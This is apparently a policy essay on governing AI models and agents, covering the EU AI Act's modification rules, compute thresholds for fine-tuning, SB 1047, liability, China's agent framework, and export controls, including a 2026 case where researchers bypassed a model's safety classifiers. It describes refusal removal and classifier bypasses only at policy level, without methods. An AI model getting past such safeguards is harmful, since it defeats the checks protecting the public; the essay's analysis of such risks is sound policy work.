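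Agents cause a deeper problem because Article 25 assumes that somebody decides what a system is for. Suppose a provider adds planning and tool use to an assistant, and a university connects the assistant to its internal systems. The agent might start grading students as part of a broader task, although nobody deployed it to do that. Schnurr considers the rule poorly suited to a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour. Narrow permissions would help, for example by blocking access to exam papers so that the agent can't grade them.

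Changing a system that is already high-risk can also trigger new duties. The system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Schnurr suggests that fine-tuning, extra tools, agent scaffolding and revised standing instructions could all qualify, so this rule can cover add-ons that involve no training. But a provider can reduce the number of changes that count by describing more of them in the original assessment.

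The rule also applies to each system separately. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system in a way it had planned and declared, so the change does not count as a substantial modification. The alarm system may now miss patients in trouble, even though nobody has changed it. No single company in this example is responsible for the combination of systems, although the supposed strength of a deployment-based trigger is that it looks at the actual combination.

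Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a customer who changes an AI system into a high-risk one becomes its new provider. The original provider must then give the customer technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps a general assistant out of the high-risk category therefore also frees its maker from having to help a customer who ignores that exclusion.

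Such a customer would still have some information. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, makers of general-purpose models must document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build on them, though makers of some open-source models are exempt. Article 25 also requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but a company that has broken its supplier's terms is poorly placed to ask for one.

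### What applies in late 2026

Most of this is not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 25. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates.

| Rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2, 2025; the Commission has had the power to impose fines since August 2, 2026 |
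| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | In force since December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses in the eight listed areas | Start on December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Start on August 2, 2028 |

The EU's capability-based rules already apply, while most of its purpose-based rules do not, partly because companies had no technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

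The delay has a lasting effect because if a high-risk system is already in service when the rules start, they will generally apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private employer who installs a ranking tool in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore avoid the rules for years, while one who improves the tool might not. Mayer Brown says it is unclear whether the new dates also apply to public authorities.

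The new ban on sexual deepfakes shows that a rule about use can still place a duty on the maker. It covers companies that sell a system for making such images, deployers who use one to make them, and companies that sell a system without reasonable measures to prevent them. A seller that never intended this use can therefore break the law by failing to guard against it.

### The one-third guideline

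Article 25 concerns systems and their purposes, so it doesn't settle who is responsible when somebody retrains a general-purpose model. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act leaves this open. The Commission filled the gap in July 2025 with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indicator of such a change.

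If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold. That is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

The eight-hour budget in Wei and colleagues' hacking experiment shows how high this is. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so a run lasting the full eight hours would use

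8 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

which is about 290,000 times less than a third of 10²⁵. To reach the line, the modifier would need 2.3 million chip-hours, or about 96 days on a thousand chips. At the same rental price of about $4.50 an hour, this would cost more than $10 million. An adversary with a few million dollars, such as the one OpenAI had in mind when it tested gpt-oss, could stay below it.

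The formula for training computation, 6 × P × D, shows what the guideline measures. Fine-tuning leaves the number of weights, P, unchanged, so P cancels out when the modification is divided by the original training:

(6 × P × D′) / (6 × P × D) = D′ / D

Here D is the amount of text in the original training and D′ the amount in the modification. In effect, a modification exceeds the guideline's threshold if it uses more than a third as much text as the original training, whether that text is poems or virology papers. For the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, a third would be about 183 billion tokens, or 600 times as many as they used for fine-tuning on biology.

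The Commission wanted small companies to be able to adapt models without doing a large developer's paperwork, and was not trying to catch saboteurs. It says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Even then, they have to document only the modification. If the original model had systemic risk, though, they must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the new version. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the threshold today. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation.

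Lowering the fraction would not help much. A threshold low enough to cover a $36 conversion would also cover work by students, translators and clinics, because the amount of computation used in a small modification is almost no guide to its danger. A better test would be based on what the modification was meant to teach the model, or which safeguards it removed. Officials would then need to see the training examples, which they could get from a company but not from somebody working at home.

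When a modification falls below the threshold, the original developer still has duties for the model it released, including any tests it has promised under the EU's code of practice. But the rules for models don't require anyone to test the modified version or tell the Commission that it exists.

### California's SB 1047

California nearly made the original developer responsible for such modifications. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither a model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure with at least $500 million in damage.

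The derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The original developer would therefore have had duties relating to other people's scaffolding, tools and cheap fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a copy with more computation than that, at a cost above $10 million, would have made a new covered model and become responsible for it.

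California's threshold for fine-tuning was 30% of its threshold for original training, close to the EU's one-third. The main difference was below these thresholds, where California would have kept the original developer responsible for the altered copy, while the EU assigns no new model duties to anyone.

Opponents argued that a developer who publishes weights cannot control what strangers do with them, and that the risk of lawsuits would discourage openness. The bill partly addressed these concerns by requiring only reasonable care and limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. For open-weight models, though, the duty of care would mostly have applied before release, when developers would have had to consider what cheap add-ons might do. For these models, a rule about derivatives therefore works much like a capability-based trigger.

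Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Newsom was asking for a trigger based on deployment, but his criticism about small models also applies to the one-third guideline, because a small, specialised modification can matter more than a large, general one.

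### Vetted access to hosted models

The provider of a hosted model can vary its safeguards depending on who is using it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a programme to give vetted life-science institutions a less restricted version. An approved laboratory can then get help with pathogen work that the ordinary version would refuse. This resembles an end-use control, except that a company decides who gets access.

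Vetting users gives a provider information that a request doesn't contain. A provider that had already checked Hugging Face's identity, for example, could have let the company investigate the attack on its systems without turning to an open model.

Vetting burdens people who are hard to check, such as independent researchers or a hospital in a country where the provider has no staff. Approved users may be careless or have their accounts stolen, so the provider still has to monitor vetted accounts. Once a downloadable model has a dangerous skill, vetting no longer limits access to it, and for hacking that may happen within months.

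### Liability for what others add

Courts can hold a developer responsible for a modification even if no regulator has classified the model beforehand. Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey examined this possibility in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer for the research organisation RAND. In an American negligence case, the injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. If another person's misuse or modification was foreseeable, it does not necessarily excuse the developer.

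Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that developers face significant legal exposure when others misuse or modify their systems, and more if they neglect the industry's best safety practices. They stress that this is uncertain because courts in different states may treat the same modification differently.

Courts might have to decide questions like those in two older cases about machinery. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for defective design, because the employer had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a shop had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The same court held that a manufacturer could still be liable for failing to warn users about the danger of such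 a modification.

An open-weight model's refusals are a little like the guard on the grinder. A developer could cite *Robinson* and argue that the model was safe until somebody removed its refusals. An injured person could reply that the developer released the weights knowing how easily people remove refusals. The duty to warn in *Liriano* would help little, because a warning protects a worker who doesn't know that a guard is missing but doesn't stop somebody who removed the refusals on purpose.

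In the EU, a new product liability directive applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, and it treats a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control as the manufacturer of the modified product. Like Article 25, this shifts responsibility to the modifier. A victim can then sue the modifier if it is a business, but probably not if it is anonymous.

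Liability doesn't require anyone to predict every add-on, because a court only has to decide whether the developer should have expected the one that caused the harm. The court acts after the harm is done, but the usual reply is that fear of being sued makes companies take precautions, and that insurers can demand precautions in advance. This is persuasive for losses a company could pay, but when the damage would bankrupt it many times over, the threat of a lawsuit is weaker than the damage would justify because the company could pay for only a fraction of it.

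### China's framework for agents

China has begun to vary its expectations of AI agents by field. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three government bodies, including the internet regulator, issued the guidelines on May 8. HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) says they set priorities for 19 kinds of use, in sectors such as energy, healthcare, the courts and banking. HKU calls this approach top-down and contrasts it with the bottom-up framework for agents that Singapore issued in January 2026.

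The framework, which the newsletter Sinocism published in Chinese with a translation, defines agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, so it covers the assembled system rather than the model alone. It supports mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security, and more generally encourages companies to follow the relevant standards. An agent that books restaurants could therefore face lighter requirements than one that works in a hospital, even if both use the same model and scaffold.

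The framework also calls for standards on how agents connect to software tools, online services and hardware. Such standards could help officials check add-ons at the point of connection, because connections that follow a common protocol are easier to inspect or block than improvised ones. The framework calls for tools that can detect, interrupt and reverse an agent's forbidden behaviour as well.

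But the framework is meant to promote agents as well as control them, partly by making them easier to develop, adapt and use. Common connections would make conversion cheaper for everyone, including people who want to misuse agents. The framework is a policy document, so its effect will depend largely on mandatory standards that officials have yet to write. Those standards will be easier to enforce against a hospital or a railway company than against someone running an agent at home.

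### Uses that nobody reports

A purpose-based rule works best when the use leaves evidence. A company that sells a recruiting tool has contracts and customers, and rejected applicants can complain. Someone who converts a model privately leaves little such evidence. The Act's eight high-risk areas also do not include hacking or weapons design.

Defenders of the EU's approach can answer that nobody expected criminals to file conformity assessments, that criminal law already covers the attack, and that the Act's separate rules for the most capable models address the gravest risks. This is fair, but it means the EU depends on those capability-based rules to prevent the most dangerous private conversions.

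Deployment-based triggers are less likely to act too late when the user is a known organisation. Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers will have to complete a conformity assessment before putting a system into service, so safeguards should be in place before it is used on any applicant or patient. Providers will also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include misuse that results from interaction with other systems. They could therefore have to plan for some add-ons in advance, even though the system's purpose is what triggers the rules.

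## Export controls on AI models and agents

According to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, governments can apply control lists and end-use controls to AI models. Between January 2025 and October 2026, the United States tried both, and China drafted a control list.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration announced the first such control on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, and to send the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that nobody could export such weights to the lowest of three tiers of countries. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered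 in the top tier could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards.

The rule thus treated a model as a file that somebody might copy or steal. It exempted open-weight models, along with closed models below the threshold, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this controlled the creation of large models while leaving people free to fine-tune published ones cheaply. A company could also have exempted its own model by publishing the weights. The exemption therefore favoured a kind of release that nobody can reverse, though few companies would give away a leading model just to avoid the rule.

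In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. For the next year, when officials discussed AI regulation, they talked mainly about removing it.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards. Anthropic trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block anything that looks like help with an attack.

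Only a set of filters separated a product on sale to the public from Mythos 5, which Anthropic would give only to vetted defenders. Anyone who got past all the filters would in effect have had the restricted product.

By June 12 the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. That afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main demand, that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

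In American export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated abroad. The letter therefore covered some of Anthropic's own staff in California. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, had set a script to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* records that the replies stopped at 9:59 that evening, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

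Nationality was a poor predictor of who might misuse the models. If Anthropic had been able to apply the letter exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian hospital lost access. The actual shutdown also cut off defenders, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

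Access came back in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the same day OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

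Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first. The government could rely on knowing who its users were. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safety depended much more on the filters, and it stayed unavailable until Anthropic had strengthened them.

### How thin a barrier may be

Lutnick's letter made no distinction between the two versions. It treated a dangerous ability behind filters the same as one without filters, at least after somebody had found a gap in them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that one narrow bypass doesn't justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. No company can make a model that resists every bypass, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases of leading models.

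Anthropic also argued that the bypass provided almost no uplift. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic was judging its own product a few weeks after filing confidentially to go public. But the other models were already available, so anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The government has published nothing that contradicts Anthropic's findings.

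Part of Anthropic's case rests on a *safety margin* around the abilities it wants to block. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still obtains nothing dangerous. Anthropic says the bypasses reported by the end of June fall within this margin. A more serious bypass would unlock a particular harmful task, and the most serious kind, a *universal* bypass, would unlock a whole class of them. Nobody had found a universal bypass of Fable 5 by the time it returned.

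The government's case is harder to assess because officials have said so little about it. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said another part of the Commerce Department assesses models, but gave no details of what it had found.

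Still, there is a reasonable argument for the government's caution. A gap found within three days of a release, even a small one, is some evidence that people will find larger ones. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass of its safeguards. It relies on detecting and stopping attacks when that happens, and keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it do so. That plan is credible for a hosted model, but it leaves the model exposed between the first successful attack and the repair.

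The two sides ended the dispute without agreeing on how strong the filters had to be. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for testing.

Anthropic then proposed a scale for judging the next case, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale scores a bypass on four points:

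- how far it takes a user beyond tools that are already available;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily somebody else could discover or obtain it.

The first of these is uplift, and the last two measure how cheap the add-on is. A scale like this would let officials compare a bypass with other conversions, such as a fine-tune or a better scaffold. But it doesn't set the score at which a government should act, and the companies writing the scale would be subject to that decision.

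Four members of Congress from both parties had asked for such a standard while the models were still off. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the worrying ability was unique to these models, whether unrestricted open-weight models also had it, and whether the Commerce Department had judged every model the same way. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

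### Whether remote access is an export

Lutnick sent the order as an "is informed" letter, which the department had also used for Nvidia's chips. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One permits temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other permits a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* also describes such letters as routine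 and the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

Critics doubted that anything had been exported. When somebody in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on a computer run by its provider, which sends back only the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concentrates on foreigners inside the United States. Showing them controlled technology can count as an export to their home country (a *deemed export*), but only if somebody has "released" the technology to them. Fable 5 users never see the model's weights, source code or design.

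The Commerce Department's past statements support the critics. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over a network is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. In 2016 it added that a theoretical chance of access to technology is not a release. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

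A *Harvard Law Review* essay expects the government to cite *distillation*, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The government could then argue that enough access to a model's answers might amount to access to the technology. The essay replies that programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the law does not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This is a good answer for users in the United States but less helpful for users abroad, because sending them a finished program can be an ordinary export.

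Distillation differs from the danger that worried officials in June, because a criminal who persuades a model to write an attack has no need to copy the model. Another legal theory addresses that danger more directly by treating the model's answers as exports. A separate article in Just Security points out that American rules define controlled technology by its content, so a detailed plan for a missile guidance system is controlled whether an engineer or a chatbot wrote it. Under this theory, a provider would have to block or get licenses for particular answers but could leave the rest of the service unchanged. However, Lutnick's letter named two models and did not specify any kind of answer.

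American export rules do not cover software that has been widely disseminated, an exemption that matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used it, but this fits poorly with the argument that users never receive the model, because Anthropic gave users access and kept the software. A developer that had published its weights would have a far better claim. In June the Commerce Department could stop a hosted model within hours, though on doubtful legal authority. It would have had no practical means of stopping a downloaded model, and probably no authority to do so.

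Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, but Lutnick withdrew the letter a week later, before any court could settle the matter. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". This helps explain why Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the officially voluntary review of new models a de facto licensing system.

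### China's Announcement No. 48

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, lists 23 AI technologies under the headings of large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The other 17 concern biomedicine and solar power.

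The annex gives three measures for large models: 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation, 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights), or a place in the world's top ten. The first is the figure the Biden administration had used. The second can cover models that the first misses, because many large models are *sparse*, meaning that they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. In the formula for training computation, 6 × P × D, P then counts only the weights in use. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights, uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes

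6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is about a eleventh of the computation threshold, although the model is large enough to meet the second measure.

Unlike the other two measures, rank depends on other models, so a model can drop out of the top ten simply because better ones have appeared. This makes sense for protecting a technological lead, but for preventing misuse it has the same defect as the "state of the art" standard in the secret American review. The ministry also plans to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated.

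The draft lists agent technology separately from models, so it could cover scaffolding whichever model it uses. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence and core government work, and of the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data. These bans seem meant mainly to keep Chinese secrets in China, while other controls are aimed at misuse. In answers that Xinhua published, a ministry spokesperson said the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps people find software flaws. The spokesperson warned that "non-state actors" could use such technology against critical infrastructure.

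China took the opposite position to Lutnick on remote access. Its test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. According to the spokesperson, a foreign customer can use a restricted Chinese model through an app, website or programming interface, or run a slimmed-down version on a local device, without either counting as an export. Installing the full model abroad does count, but a company that installs it in its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence because the risk there is easier to control.

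The draft treats open-source technology most leniently. Anything already public through an open-source release or an academic paper falls outside the controls. For new open-source releases of AI technology, the ministry promises automatic licences, which a company can get almost as soon as it files. A Chinese developer might therefore need an ordinary licence to install a large model for one foreign bank, but only an automatic one to publish it for the whole world. The filing would tell officials about a release before it happened, which the American exemption did not. Webster observed in August that Xi Jinping had called for encouraging open source in the same speech in which he demanded security and control, and that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. Under the draft, officials could allow open releases now and tighten the licensing procedure later.

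*China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reported the list on the day it came out, but despite the title, only a duty to register had taken effect. Until the final catalogue applies, a company must register with the ministry before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or comes under foreign control. It must name the recipient, the country, the technology and its purpose. On November 2, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The ministry accepted comments on the draft until November 15, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

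### What set off each control

| | US rule, January 2025 | US letter, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings it into force | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP | A reported bypass of the safeguards on a model with strong hacking ability | Computation, size or rank for models; separate entries for agents and some hacking technology |
| Use over a network | Outside the rule | An export, according to the Commerce Department | Not an export |
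| Published weights | Exempt | Not addressed | Exempt once public; automatic licence for new releases |
| Position in early December 2026 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Draft, with registration in force |

Only the letter was based on evidence about a complete product, including its filters, and about what somebody had managed to do with it. As a result, no company could have predicted it. Anthropic could have calculated its training computation months ahead, but it could not have known that it would lose two products for more than two weeks because of a bypass that revealed no unusual ability.

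A developer can check in advance whether a model meets most of the Chinese thresholds, as it could with the 2025 rule. But a model's training computation and number of weights stay the same when a customer adds tools or a better scaffold, so thresholds based on them miss any danger this adds. The Chinese entries on agents and malicious code partly cover such additions, but only if the person who builds the dangerous combination exports it. They don't apply to someone who downloads a published model and converts it for private use.

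### Controls after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk once weights are public, "but only at the right chokepoints", meaning the points where users still get something they need through people or companies that a government can regulate. This shifts the focus of controls from the published file to whatever is still scarce.

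Computing power is an obvious candidate for export controls, since the United States already controls advanced chips. Chip controls can hinder a government or company that wants to run thousands of copies of a model, but a criminal who needs one copy for an evening can afford to rent the chips. A model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could just hold the model, and running it would take a few more. At about $4.50 per chip-hour, renting 25 costs about $113 an hour.

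Whether the rules cover a foreigner who rents American chips over a network depends, as with access to Fable 5, on whether remote use counts as an export. If it does not, the rules do not apply, because the chip stays in the country and nothing else that needs a licence leaves. The Remote Access Security Act would also close this gap, because it would cover remote access to any item under American export rules, including chips.

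Governments could also control exports of modified versions. If a firm fine-tunes a published model and keeps the result private, other people cannot simply download it. A government could require a licence before the firm sold it abroad, or forbid the sale because of the buyer's purpose. It could do the same for a commercial scaffold built for hacking. These controls would affect companies that sell conversions, but not a volunteer who posts one for free, since the new weights would then be public too.

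The best time to apply export controls is before publication, while one company still controls the weights and can decide not to release them. According to Harvard Law Review, handing over weights, unlike answering questions, is probably a release of technology, so export law has a stronger basis here than it did in June. But each government can control publication mainly by its own companies. Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot AI. For those models the Chinese government decides, and it has just promised to license such releases automatically.

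## Comparing the two triggers case by case

To choose between a capability-based and a deployment-based trigger, a government needs to know how much harm each would prevent and what each would cost. Nobody has measured either well, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how the better trigger depends on the kind of model.

### Three cases with invented numbers

Let L be the expected harm from a model without any oversight. A capability-based trigger prevents a share s of that harm and costs B, which includes the benefits lost by everyone who would have used the model harmlessly. A deployment-based trigger prevents a share r and costs D. The first has a net benefit of sL − B and the second rL − D, so the capability-based trigger is better when

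(s − r)L > B − D

Suppose L is 100, B is 40 and D is 10. The capability-based trigger has a larger downside because it restricts careful users as well as dangerous ones, so it is worth choosing only if it prevents at least 30 more units of harm than the other trigger.

| Illustrative case | s | r | Net benefit, capability-based | Net benefit, deployment-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 0.9 | 0.7 | 50 | 60 |
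| Downloadable model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50 | 0 |
| Downloadable model with close substitutes | 0.2 | 0.1 | −20 | 0 |

With a hosted model, the provider can watch for misuse and close accounts, so a rule about use prevents most of the harm. The capability-based trigger would prevent 20 more units of harm, at an extra cost of 30. With a downloadable model, hardly anyone can enforce a rule about use, and withholding the weights is far more effective. In the third case, people can already download a model nearly as good, so withholding the weights prevents little harm but costs as much as before.

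The third result would change if the harm were large enough. Withholding would be worthwhile if L were above 200, and better than the deployment-based trigger if L were above 300. At 100, a government would do better to spend money on defence, such as repairing software, as long as the defence prevents more harm than it costs. The 40 units are mostly benefits to the model's users, so officials cannot redirect them to defence. If the government drops the trigger, users get those benefits back, but the government still has to find the money for defence.

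Supporters of open weights would say that 40 is too low. Masnick (2026) describes an open letter, organised by Nvidia in July 2026, in which much of the AI industry opposed limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic had not signed by July 29. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the chips that run these models, but that doesn't show that the benefits are small. In the second case, withholding the weights would do more harm than good only if B exceeded 90.

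### Using both triggers, and learning before release

A government can use both triggers. Suppose that in the hosted case they fail independently. Together they would miss 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, of the harm. They would prevent 97 units of harm at a cost of 50, for a net benefit of 47, which is less than either achieves alone. If L were 1,000, however, the net benefit of using both would be 920, compared with 860 for the capability-based trigger and 690 for the deployment-based one. With these numbers, using both is best once L passes about 148. Adding the second trigger would help less if the same skilled attackers got past both.

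Uncertainty about L matters mainly if officials can reduce it before they commit. Suppose a downloadable model has a 90% chance of causing 20 units of harm and a 10% chance of causing 820. The average is still 100, so withholding the weights at once is still worth 50. But if the developer can hold the model back for a short time, at a cost of 5, and find out how much harm it would cause, it can release the weights if the harm is small and withhold them if it is large. Withholding them in the large-harm case has a net benefit of 698 before the cost of the delay, so this plan is worth about 65 on average.

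Releasing the weights first and learning afterwards is worth only about 7, because by then only the weak deployment-based trigger is left. So even a government that expects to approve most models has a reason to require tests before release. The example assumes that the tests give the right answer, which is hard to ensure because a model's capabilities are difficult to elicit.

The formula also adds up harms and benefits regardless of who receives them. If a clinic loses a useful model and a company avoids a break-in, the company doesn't compensate the clinic.

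### Whom withholding delays

The calculation treats s as a fixed number, but withholding a model protects people only until its would-be abusers find a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long that takes for different groups. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, copy a hosted model's abilities by training on its answers, or use a foreign model. *Opportunistic adversaries* misuse whatever is easy to get. *Defenders* include small organisations that lack an adversary's other ways of getting a model.

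Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per year, λ, of finding a substitute, so its average wait is 1/λ years. With ρ as the yearly rate at which the model discounts the future, withholding removes

ρ / (ρ + λ)

of the group's discounted time with the capability. In the main example, ρ is 0.35, sophisticated adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years. Withholding therefore costs the adversaries 27% of their discounted access and the defenders 33%. It sets back the defenders more than the people it was meant to stop.

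If harm is proportional to the adversaries' access, the same expression gives a rough value for s. At Commey's discount rate, an s of 0.9 would require an average wait of about 26 years, and an s of 0.2 about nine months. The recent open-weight lag of four to seven months would give an s of only 0.10 to 0.17. One company's decision to withhold its weights will therefore usually resemble the third case more than the second. A rule would get close to the second case only if it bound every developer that could build a similar model, including those abroad.

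This estimate probably understates the value of a delay, because a new capability may be most dangerous in its first months, before anyone has prepared for it. The estimate also doesn't cover capabilities that rivals can't reproduce for years.

Commey compares four policies: keeping control of the model, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with minimal restrictions. In the main example, the best policy is to give defenders the model 1.72 years before publication, which does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum allowed in the analysis.

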